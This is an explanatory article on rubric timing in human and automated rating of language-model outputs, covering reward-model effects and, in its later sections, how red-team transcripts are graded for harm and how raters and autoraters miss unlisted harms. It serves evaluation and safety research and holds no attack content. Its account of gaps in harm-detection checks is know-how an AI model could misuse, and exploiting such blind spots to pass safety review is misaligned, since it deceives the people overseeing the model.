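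The roles of rubric writer and rater overlap when a criterion is vague, because raters have to finish writing it. If the rubric says only that a reply should be "suitably brief", Ana has to decide what that means, and her interpretation may change after twenty replies even though the wording stays the same. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study gave bad grades to responses that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Others went back and changed their earlier grades, which takes longer but applies the new standard to every response.

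Developers can look for this kind of drift by having raters score the same response early and late. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check when people rated research ideas in two waves. A control idea appeared in both, and the change in its rating was used to measure how far the raters' standards had moved. The check is imperfect because a response can also score lower when the responses around it have improved.

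The rubric also depends on which replies its author reads. If all fifty travel replies come from one model, the author may turn that model's habits, such as opening with a greeting or ending with a tip, into criteria. Raters who then use the rubric to compare that model with a competitor will favour the model whose replies the author read, whether they see the criteria before or after the replies.

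## What the order does to preference data and reward models

Raters' choices affect a language model mainly through the reward model that developers train on those choices. If raters favor different qualities when they see the rubric first, the reward model will learn to favor those qualities too. How much this matters depends on which responses raters compare and how consistently they choose.

### From weights to rankings

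Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a number, called its reward. If *d* is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

Comparative judgment uses the same curve to turn judges' choices into a scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) checked the curve against crowdworkers' choices. It predicted them very well when the reward model had learned only from judgments of helpfulness, and slightly less well when the data also covered harm.

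The order of reading could affect the rewards themselves. Suppose a rater's idea of quality is a weighted sum of two things, accuracy and warmth. Then

*d* = *w*₁ × (A's lead in accuracy) + *w*₂ × (A's lead in warmth)

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. It predicts their choices using a similar formula with twelve qualities instead of two.

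The numbers in this example are invented. Reply A gives the right departure time curtly, and reply B gives the wrong time kindly. A scores 1 higher than B on accuracy and 1 lower on warmth. Reading-first raters give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 1.2, so *d* is −0.4 and they choose A 40% of the time. Criteria-first raters, whom the rubric has prompted to check the time, give accuracy a weight of 1.4 and warmth a weight of 0.6, so *d* is 0.8 and they choose A 69% of the time. A reward model trained on the reading-first raters' choices will rank B higher, while one trained on the criteria-first raters' choices will rank A higher.

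The weights add up to 2 in both groups, so neither group is harsher overall. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' raters gave nearly equal average scores that depended on different things. The table applies the same invented weights to other pairs.

| A compared with B | Reading-first raters choose A | Criteria-first raters choose A |
|---|---|---|
| **1 better on accuracy, 1 worse on warmth** | 40% | 69% |
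| **1 better on accuracy, equal on warmth** | 69% | 80% |
| **2 better on accuracy, 1 worse on warmth** | 60% | 90% |
| **1 better on both** | 88% | 88% |

The ranking flips only in the first row, where the two qualities conflict and neither response is far ahead. If such pairs make up a tenth of a dataset and A is better on both qualities in the rest, the two groups' overall choices will differ by only about three percentage points. A developer who looks at the overall figure could easily conclude that the order doesn't matter, even though it determines what the reward model learns about friendly but mistaken responses.

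Mixing the two orders would not solve the problem. If half the raters saw the criteria first, the whole group would choose A about 55% of the time in the first row. The reward model would give the two replies nearly equal scores, although each half had a clearer preference.

Training can also turn a small difference in reward into a much larger difference in what the model writes. A number β sets how heavily training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and this penalty, the odds that the model writes A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. Direct preference optimization relies on the same relation, as *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out.

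Suppose β is 0.2 and the model initially writes A and B equally often. With the reading-first weights, it would end up writing A 12% of the time, and with the criteria-first weights, 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this balance, and there are far more than two possible replies. But the example shows how a moderate disagreement between groups of raters could lead a model to write one kind of reply almost every time.

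### When noise hides the shift

A shift as large as the one from 40% to 69% would be easy to detect. An experiment would need only a little over 40 ratings in each group. A smaller shift is much harder to find. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560 ratings

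The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

These ratings must be independent, but ratings in preference data often are not. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people rank between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of nine produces 36 pairs, all from one person's reading of the same responses. When the researchers shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

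Raters remember a rubric once they have seen it, so an experiment on order that used one rubric throughout would need about 1,560 people in the group that reads the output first. Using a different rubric for each task would reduce the number of people needed, but not the number of independent ratings.

People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose between responses to requests they had previously made to ChatGPT, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, including 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Strong preferences seem more stable, but with so few repeats the difference could easily be due to chance.

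To estimate roughly how this inconsistency could affect an experiment, suppose each person has a settled preference but records the opposite one at random in a share ε of cases. The two sessions then match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 68% if ε is 20%. Errors at that rate shrink any difference between two groups to 60% of its true size. A five-point shift in settled preferences would look like a three-point shift, and detecting it would take about 4,350 ratings per group instead of 1,560. The calculation treats every mismatch as a reversal, but some people may have decided the second time that the responses were about the same.

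This kind of noise obscures the shift more in a study with a few hundred ratings than in a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands. If 20% of ratings were reversed at random, the invented 40% would become 44% and the 69% would become 61%. Both would be closer to 50% but still on opposite sides of it, so with enough data the reward model's ranking would still flip.

However, the errors may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that inconsistency in two sets of ratings leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and changed many majority labels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion until asked for one, then construct it from whatever cues are available. A rubric is a strong cue, so whether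 raters read it first may matter most for those who had no firm view.

Some researchers discard weak preferences. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen the weakest preference strength, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its predictions only on pairs where one response was "much better". This should also remove many of the close pairs that a small change in weights could reverse. But the remaining data will be less useful for learning how to choose between two responses of similar quality, which a developer with a good model often needs to know.

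A more sensitive experiment would compare the weights instead of the percentages. Researchers could have other people score each response for accuracy and warmth, then fit the formula separately to the choices of criteria-first and reading-first raters. A higher weight on accuracy in the criteria-first group would reveal the shift even if both groups chose A equally often overall. Estimating useful weights may not require an enormous dataset. With only 291 pairs, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people outside its training data.

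### Whether the shift is a bias

We can call the shift from 40% to 69% a bias only if we know which figure is closer to what the developer wanted to measure. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear what they want to measure. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. Coyne explains how developers should choose, instruct and check annotators in each role, but does not discuss when annotators should see the criteria.

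Raters should see the criteria first if their job is to apply the designers' judgment to more responses. The designers want the data to reflect their own weights, so if they care more about giving the right time than about a friendly greeting, the shift to 69% is a success. It would be a bias only if the rubric misstated what they wanted, perhaps because nobody had thought about the weights and it listed accuracy and warmth as equals. The designers can check this by judging some of the responses themselves. On Coyne's account, they have no reason to defer to a rater who disagrees with them.

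When raters supply evidence about facts, the better order is whichever makes them right more often. For the train reply that is probably criteria first, because a criterion about the departure time prompts raters to do the sum. The choice is harder when raters know more than the rubric's author. Coyne points to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of fairly reliable judges is more reliable than a single judge. The theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but raters who all read the same rubric first may all repeat its mistakes. Doctors checking a medication dose could therefore record their own verdict before reading the rubric, and the developer could examine every case in which the rubric changed a doctor's mind.

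Showing raters the designers' criteria first could spoil evidence about the raters' own preferences. Coyne's example is whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is offensive, which depends on the community's standards. If a rubric defined offensiveness, the ratings would reflect its author's standards more than the community's. For such questions, the 40% from raters who read the outputs first is the better estimate, as long as those raters resemble the community and record their choice before they see any criteria. Even then, a first impression may not be what the developer needs, since users who liked the friendly train reply would presumably like it less after missing the train.

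Raters with authority should not have to apply the designers' criteria, because then the designers would be making the decision. Coyne considers it inconsistent to give raters authority and also train them on worked examples until they agree with the designers. But a representative group could exercise its authority by writing the criteria. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. If people applied them instead, they would be extending the group's judgment, so they should see its criteria before reading any responses.

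One set of replies can call for several of these roles, so Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. For the train reply, trained raters with a rubric could check the time, while ordinary users could choose the reply they liked better before seeing any criteria. Someone would still have to decide how much accuracy should count against warmth, and Coyne leaves open who, but the developer would at least have to make that decision openly. When raters give a single overall preference, the weights depend partly on whether they read the rubric or the replies first.

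### What laboratories told raters in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic instructed their raters very differently in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers screened the contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The written instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gave examples of each and explained what to do when they conflicted. The contractors therefore knew the criteria before they read a response, but on the form they gave an overall rating from 1 to 7 before answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response gave harmful advice.

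Ouyang and colleagues also deliberately changed the priorities in their instructions. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This changed what the instructions said rather than when people read them, and it probably had a much larger effect than any difference in timing.

The instructions also changed as the project went on, so raters may have weighed the criteria differently in different months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to detect labels that change over time. A developer who changed the rubric's position on the screen halfway through a project would need the same checks.

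Bai and colleagues mostly let Anthropic's crowdworkers decide what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more strictly checked one. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. A criterion such as "all links work" might have prevented this even if workers had seen it after reading the responses, because they could still have gone back and clicked the links.

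OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's detailed instructions may not explain the difference, because the two projects also had different tasks and raters, and they measured agreement between different people. OpenAI's careful screening does not seem to explain its figure either, because a second group of contractors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

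Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's project fits the evidence role better. On this reading, both companies gave instructions that were reasonable for their purposes, although neither was fully consistent. OpenAI told contractors to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne doubts that the contractors could tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Showing them a rubric earlier wouldn't resolve this unless the rubric said whose standard to apply.

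### Guidelines for people and for models

By 2025, some developers were giving annotators separate criteria for each pair of responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI did this to build reward models. For each pair, a language model described the task, listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the responses. Human annotators then chose, following the guideline and a longer protocol.

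Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of their annotation protocol helped by having the same annotators work on three different sets of pairs. Annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses for the first set, and also saw criteria written for each pair for the second. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which allowed search engines and language models. The researchers used the results to improve a reward model that had averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Its average rose by 0.4 points with unguided annotation, 1.1 with the criteria and 3.2 with the full protocol.

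The criteria apparently helped, but the evidence is weak. Before any annotation, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7-point gain from adding the criteria. The much larger gain from the full protocol suggests that annotators needed ways to check facts more than a list of qualities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines make annotators more consistent but may miss the preferences of minorities.

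In *AIR*, by contrast, detailed criteria made the results slightly worse. The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct annotated responses under six sets of instructions, and the researchers used its choices to train a smaller model. In one version, the annotating model compared two responses, explained their strengths and weaknesses, and followed a general description of what each score meant. The model trained on those choices averaged 41.23 across five benchmarks. The most detailed version replaced the general description with several yes-or-no questions written for each request, and the average fell by 0.9 points to 40.33.

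Most of this fall came from one benchmark, ArenaHard, and the trained model did slightly better on two of the other four. He and colleagues suggest that the checklist narrowed the annotating model's judgment. This seems plausible, because the model was prompted to base its scores on how many questions it had answered "yes" and how well the response met each criterion. A merit that wasn't on the checklist would have added little to a response's score.

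But the questions may have been poor. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote them from the conversation and the user's request, without seeing the responses. *RubricBench* found that criteria written by models could be considerably worse than those written by people. The position of the questions may also have mattered. They came after both responses in the prompt, so the annotating model had processed the responses before it reached the questions. He and colleagues did not try putting the questions earlier, so their result doesn't show whether criteria work better before or after the responses.

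The results from Skywork AI and *AIR* are not a clean comparison of people with models, because Skywork AI's criteria drew on the actual responses, its annotators could check facts, and its researchers measured the quality of a reward model instead of a chatbot. *AIR* also found that scoring one response at a time, without guidelines, worked better than any of the comparisons, with an average of 43.45. Yang and colleagues' lawyers did better with comparisons, so advice about how people should rate may not hold for autoraters.

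### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually look for a formula that describes how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead influenced people to choose the way a formula assumes. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

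The researchers tested three rules for choosing. Under *partial return*, people prefer the route that earned more points. Under *regret*, they prefer the route with the better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision either way. Under *change in expected return*, people prefer the route that most raised the vehicle's expected total score, including points earned along the way. This rule differs from regret only when chance affects the game, so most of the experiments left it out and compared the other two.

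In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices moved strongly towards whichever rule the numbers reflected. This suggests that seeing a rubric could affect raters even if nobody tells them how to use it.

Training people to apply a rule also worked, with ten people in each group. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Each group of nine people was asked either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift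 towards its intended rule. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices based on change in expected return. The question moved people significantly towards regret, but not towards change in expected return.

An algorithm can usually learn more from people's choices when they follow the rule it assumes. But it learned less from people trained to apply partial return than from people without the training, even though the trained group followed the rule closely. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of partial return, which can leave an algorithm unable to distinguish between different goals. Raters who apply a rubric consistently could similarly produce data that fits the Bradley-Terry formula well but lacks information the reward model needs.

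Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. They could separate the two because they had taught everyone how the game awarded points. Letters of condolence have no such scoring system, so if raters choose a different letter after reading a rubric, they may be expressing the same values more clearly, or they may have adopted those of the rubric's writer.

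The experiments also did not test when to show a rubric. They compared guidance with no guidance, since the control groups never received the numbers or the training. The researchers also note that chatbot training usually concerns single replies, for which the rules mostly make the same predictions.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also turn a rubric directly into a reward, without collecting any preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how they did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. As the model in training produced responses, an autorater decided whether each one met each criterion. The reward was the share of the available weight that the response earned:

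reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria it met) / (sum of all the weights)

The researchers set the weights by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a common pitfall.

Suppose a rubric for the train question treats the right time as essential, the one-sentence limit as important and a friendly tone as optional. The friendly reply with the wrong time would score 0.15 (0.3 out of 2.0), while a blunt "Leave at 13:35" would score 0.85. The order in which a person reads cannot affect these weights, because the developer fixes them before the model writes anything.

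Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the autorater the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, which they describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A model trained with these single scores scored 35.9% on 1,000 medical conversations. Models trained with an autorater that had no rubric scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the autorater could see a reference answer.

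The medical test favoured this method somewhat, because it also graded responses with physician-written rubrics. The relative gain over an autorater without a rubric was up to 31% on that test, but at most 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which need no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than criteria written for each one. Rubrics that the language model wrote without a reference answer produced a score of only 32.0% on the medical conversations. With a reference answer, its rubrics did about as well as those written by people.

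Developers continued to use rubrics this way in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes using them to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, including some that involve images. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics can help even when answers can be checked, for example by penalising faulty steps in a mathematical solution that reaches the right result. They also cite a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for the rest worked better than using either alone.

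A fixed sum makes any gap in the rubric more serious. If the rubric doesn't mention the train reply's tip about live departures, a human rater who has seen the criteria first may still give the reply some credit for it, but the fixed sum gives none. The tip also adds a sentence, so a model that offered it would lose the points for keeping to one sentence, and training would teach the model to leave it out.

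## Grading red-team transcripts for harm

If a safety rubric leaves out a kind of harm, a developer may release a model without knowing that it can cause that harm. Developers look for harmful behavior through *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to get a model to produce harmful output. Raters then read the transcripts and decide whether the model produced anything harmful, what kind of harm it was and how severe it was. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes annotators who used detailed guidelines with four categories of harm and four levels of severity, from safe to high.

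Raters have to judge what the model did, which can differ from what the user wanted. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce. Wan, who labelled the responses, did not count this as harmful. Under Wan's written criterion, a response to a serious request counted as harmful if it gave any steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For milder requests, such as one for fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count.

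### Listed and unlisted harms

Suppose raters read 100 harmful transcripts. The rubric covers the harm in 80 of them, such as instructions for a weapon, but not in the other 20, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely user to drop their friends. The table shows how many each group of raters might catch. All the numbers are invented.

| | Reading-first raters | Criteria-first raters |
|---|---|---|
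| **80 listed harms** | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| **20 unlisted harms** | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| **All 100 harms** | 68 | 78 |

The criteria-first raters catch ten more harms overall but only half as many of the unlisted ones. Whether they stay ahead depends on how much of the harm the rubric covers. If *u* is the share of harms that are unlisted, the two groups catch these shares of the total:

reading-first: 0.7 × (1 − *u*) + 0.6 × *u* = 0.7 − 0.1*u*

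criteria-first: 0.9 × (1 − *u*) + 0.3 × *u* = 0.9 − 0.6*u*

Both groups catch 66% of harms when *u*, the share of harms the rubric doesn't list, is 0.4. Above that, reading-first raters catch more. This threshold depends heavily on the invented catch rates. If seeing the rubric early reduced the share of unlisted harms that raters caught only from 60% to 50%, criteria-first raters would catch more harms overall until two thirds of the harms were unlisted. Nobody has measured this loss for safety rubrics, and the study in which radiologists missed a gorilla in a lung scan had no comparison group.

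A developer who wants to discover new kinds of harm, rather than count harmful transcripts, needs to catch each kind only once. If an unlisted harm appears in five transcripts and raters catch each one independently, the chance of catching it at least once is 99% for reading-first raters and 83% for criteria-first raters. If it appears in only two, the chances fall to 84% and 51%. Showing the rubric early would therefore hurt discovery most when the harm is rare.

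Lists of harms used in practice have gaps. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers to tag each transcript with up to two of 20 topics. The researchers had compiled the topics from published lists of harms, industry guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in their data. Reviewers still often chose "Other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive. However, the tags described what the attacker wanted, so they don't show how many unlisted harms the model produced.

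Wan and colleagues found that an automatic tool's list of harms left out far more than the invented 20%. They applied eight automatic grading methods to the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which Wan had labelled harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48, and 23 of those answered requests for misinformation, for which the tool has no category. At least 48% of the harmful responses were therefore of a kind that the tool did not list. The share was so high partly because of the requests the researchers used.

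Misses like these can also make one model look much safer than another when the two are similar. By Wan's labels, two of Meta's Llama models gave harmful responses at rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. With another of the automatic tools, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, mostly because the tool missed 14 of the second model's harmful answers to misinformation requests.

### False alarms

Raters can also flag harmless transcripts. Suppose both groups in the example go on to read 900 harmless transcripts. Criteria-first raters, who are looking for violations, wrongly flag 5% of them, and reading-first raters wrongly flag 3%. Criteria-first raters then flag 123 transcripts in all, of which 63% are harmful, while reading-first raters flag 95, of which 72% are harmful. These rates are invented too, and with a good rubric, criteria-first raters could be the ones who raise fewer false alarms, for example because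 they know that obvious jokes don't count.

The way a project combines the answers to a long rubric can itself produce false alarms. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters answered 16 questions about possible harms in each of 350 conversations with a chatbot, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe. If a rater had a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and the mistakes were independent, she would flag about 15% of harmless conversations.

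Whether false alarms outnumber missed harms depends on how common harm is. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people checked 76 responses an autorater had labeled unsafe and 76 it had labeled safe. They changed 11.33% of the "unsafe" labels and 1.67% of the "safe" ones, which suggests the autorater was too strict. But if it labeled 50 of 1,000 responses unsafe, the same rates would produce about six false alarms and 16 missed harms.

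### Why safety raters disagree

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate, from 0 to 4, how well the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". The reviewers had no detailed definition of "bad". Agreement between the reviewers and the attackers, who had rated their own success, was only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings.

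A written rule does not necessarily increase agreement. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave raters one rule from a safety policy, such as the rule against hate speech, and asked whether the model had broken it. They also matched many raters to the subject, so doctors judged medical conversations and members of a demographic group judged attacks on that group. Agreement was 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to broken or not broken, about the same as in the 2022 study. The two studies used different measures and conversations, so the rule may have helped with material that was harder to judge.

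The raters' written reasons show that the rule left some cases unclear. Some raters thought a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, and others did not. Some blamed the attacker when the model behaved well at first but gave way later. A policy could settle either point in one sentence, which might work equally well whether raters read it before or after the transcript, since a rater who has noticed the story only needs to know whether fiction counts. Reading the rule first could help more when raters have to find a single bad reply in a long conversation, and the conversations in Weidinger and colleagues' study averaged 16 turns.

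Raters also differ in what they recognise as harmful. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which is not a reliable difference. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. If a rubric mentioned only open insults, showing it first might lead them to disregard the harms they are best placed to notice.

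In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. To tell these apart, they trained a simple model to predict each rater's labels from features of a conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and compared the rules it learned with rules learned from experts' labels. The conversations and ratings came from Aroyo and colleagues' dataset.

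Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's last reply. They marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. This mistake could change many labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels for the request alone often disagreed with labels for the whole exchange, mostly because models had answered malicious requests safely. Telling raters which part to judge before they read should help, since a vicious message from the user could easily affect how they judge a mild reply.

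Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the policy was unclear. Showing raters the policy earlier would not fix that. Differences in values are even harder to resolve, because the policy has to take a side, as prescriptive annotation does on purpose.

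*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found high agreement on harm ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799. For one model, more than half of the disagreements were about whether a reply was a standard refusal or just "not at all harmful". Neither label would count as a failure, so these disagreements would not change whether the model was judged to have failed.

High agreement can also mislead if harm is rare. Chance-corrected measures of agreement such as kappa have the form

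κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each flag 5% of transcripts at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so if they agree on 95% of transcripts, kappa is only 0.47. If each flags half of the transcripts, chance agreement is 50%, and agreeing on 95% gives a kappa of 0.90. This may explain two results in *CourtGuard* (2026), where three annotators applied a published safety policy to several sets of 100 responses. They were unanimous on 92% of one set and 93% of another, but kappa was 0.53 for one and 0.89 for the other.

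### With and without a written policy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some human raters a written safety policy and withheld it from others. Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison using OpenAI's older model GPT-4o as an automated rater, with four prompts from earlier red-teaming papers. Two of the prompts stated criteria for harm. The table shows how GPT-4o's verdicts differed from Wan's labels.

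| Prompt | Missed harms (out of 48) | False alarms (out of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerical scale, no criteria** | 16 | 16 |
| **Numerical scale, with criteria** | 7 | 24 |
| **Yes or no, no criteria** | 10 | 12 |
| **Yes or no, with criteria** | 9 | 8 |

On a numerical scale, the prompt with criteria missed fewer than half as many harms as the one without criteria, but raised more false alarms. With yes-or-no answers, it mainly differed by raising fewer false alarms. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the criteria, because the prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the numerical prompt without criteria left out the user's request, which the autorater needed to interpret the response.

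Severity also needs a definition. Using the same scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found that 4.6% of responses were harmful if scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful, and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Such figures are hard to interpret when papers don't define harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define it and only five developed their own definition.

Wan's labels are also a limited standard. Wan was the only labeller and saw the criterion beside each response, so the labels are criteria-first and may leave out harms that the criterion did not cover. But Wan wrote the criterion after labelling 520 other responses, which gave it a chance to change before the main labelling began and should have reduced criteria drift.

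Even when people know the rule, they often disagree with the official label in difficult cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators judged each response, knowing the risk category and the relevant rule. A language model wrote the labels, and many of the responses were deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe. Individual annotators matched the labels 72.6% of the time, and their majority vote matched 82.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the model's labels.

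Two studies compare policy experts with a broader group of raters, with opposite results. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, experts who write guidelines for raters disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that only the experts considered unsafe and 4% that only the crowd did. The crowd flagged far fewer conversations even with a list of 16 specific questions on the screen, so a list evidently does not make crowdworkers judge as experts do.

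Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, studied generated images instead of text. For 25% of the images, most of the experts, who had trained on specific safety policies, judged the image safe, but a diverse group of raters judged it unsafe. The diverse raters were especially likely to see bias that the experts had not marked, while the experts marked violence that the diverse raters had not. This resembles the invented example if the policies described violence well and bias poorly. Rastogi and colleagues suspect gaps in the policies, but the policies may not be the cause, because the experts were also different people and chose between "safe" and "unsafe" while the diverse raters used a scale from 0 to 4.

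### How close autoraters come to experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested how closely autoraters could match human scores. One of its four datasets, HarmBench, contains responses to harmful requests. Three people had marked each response 0 or 1 for whether the model carried out the request, giving a total from 0 to 3. Five autoraters then predicted that total.

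The researchers gave each of five autoraters the original rubric in a single prompt, then tried more elaborate methods. The original rubric worked best for all five. With it, GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 of a point. Splitting the rubric into smaller weighted criteria raised the error to 23.5%, and having a language model rewrite it in more detail raised the error to 43.6%. Four of the autoraters had almost exactly the same error with the rewritten rubric, so it may have led them all to give nearly every response the same score.

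This is a useful warning against adding detail to a rubric without checking the result, though none of the autoraters was a leading model by the end of 2026. It is weaker evidence that autoraters can replace expert judgment of harm. Dev and colleagues describe the human scores as expert scores, but the human raters also used a fixed rubric. If the rubric left out a harm, the human raters and the autorater could both ignore it and still agree perfectly.

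Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, though not on safety. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower on school essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, but only the essay difference was statistically reliable. Three people took part in each comparison. The researchers call this a preliminary pilot and recommend checking any autorater against experts in the field before using it.

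### Reading twice

Raters could try to get the benefits of both orders by reading each transcript twice. On the first pass, without the rubric, the rater records whether anything in the transcript seems harmful, how severe it is and, in a sentence, what is wrong. The form then locks her answers and displays the rubric. She rereads the transcript and scores each criterion, and the project keeps both sets of scores.

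Keeping both the free rating and the rubric rating lets researchers learn from the differences. If a rater flags a transcript only on the free reading, the rubric may have a gap, or she may have disliked something that was merely rude. If she flags it only under the rubric, she may have missed a listed harm the first time, or the rubric may be too broad. Her written explanation helps someone else decide which. When two raters gave very different ratings, Weidinger and colleagues had a third read the transcript and both explanations before giving a verdict, and they kept all three ratings.

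In the invented example, the free reading would catch 56 listed and 12 unlisted harms. If the second pass raised the number of listed harms caught to 72, the same as for criteria-first raters, the total would be 84, more than either order would catch alone. But this assumes that raters who have called a transcript harmless are willing to change their minds.

Radiologists in a similar experiment rarely revised their judgments after seeing an AI tool's conclusions. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from the tool. Eleven saw its conclusions from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the conclusions and could revise it. These eight revised 70 of their 10,560 judgments, which was about 5% of the judgments where they had disagreed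 with the tool.

If raters were as reluctant as radiologists to revise their judgments, a second pass would recover only about one of the 24 listed harms they had missed, for a total of 69 instead of 84. A rubric should prompt more revision than that, because raters have to answer every item on it, whereas a radiologist can glance at a tool's opinion and move on. Developers could encourage revision by treating the rubric scores as a new judgment instead of asking raters whether to correct the old one.

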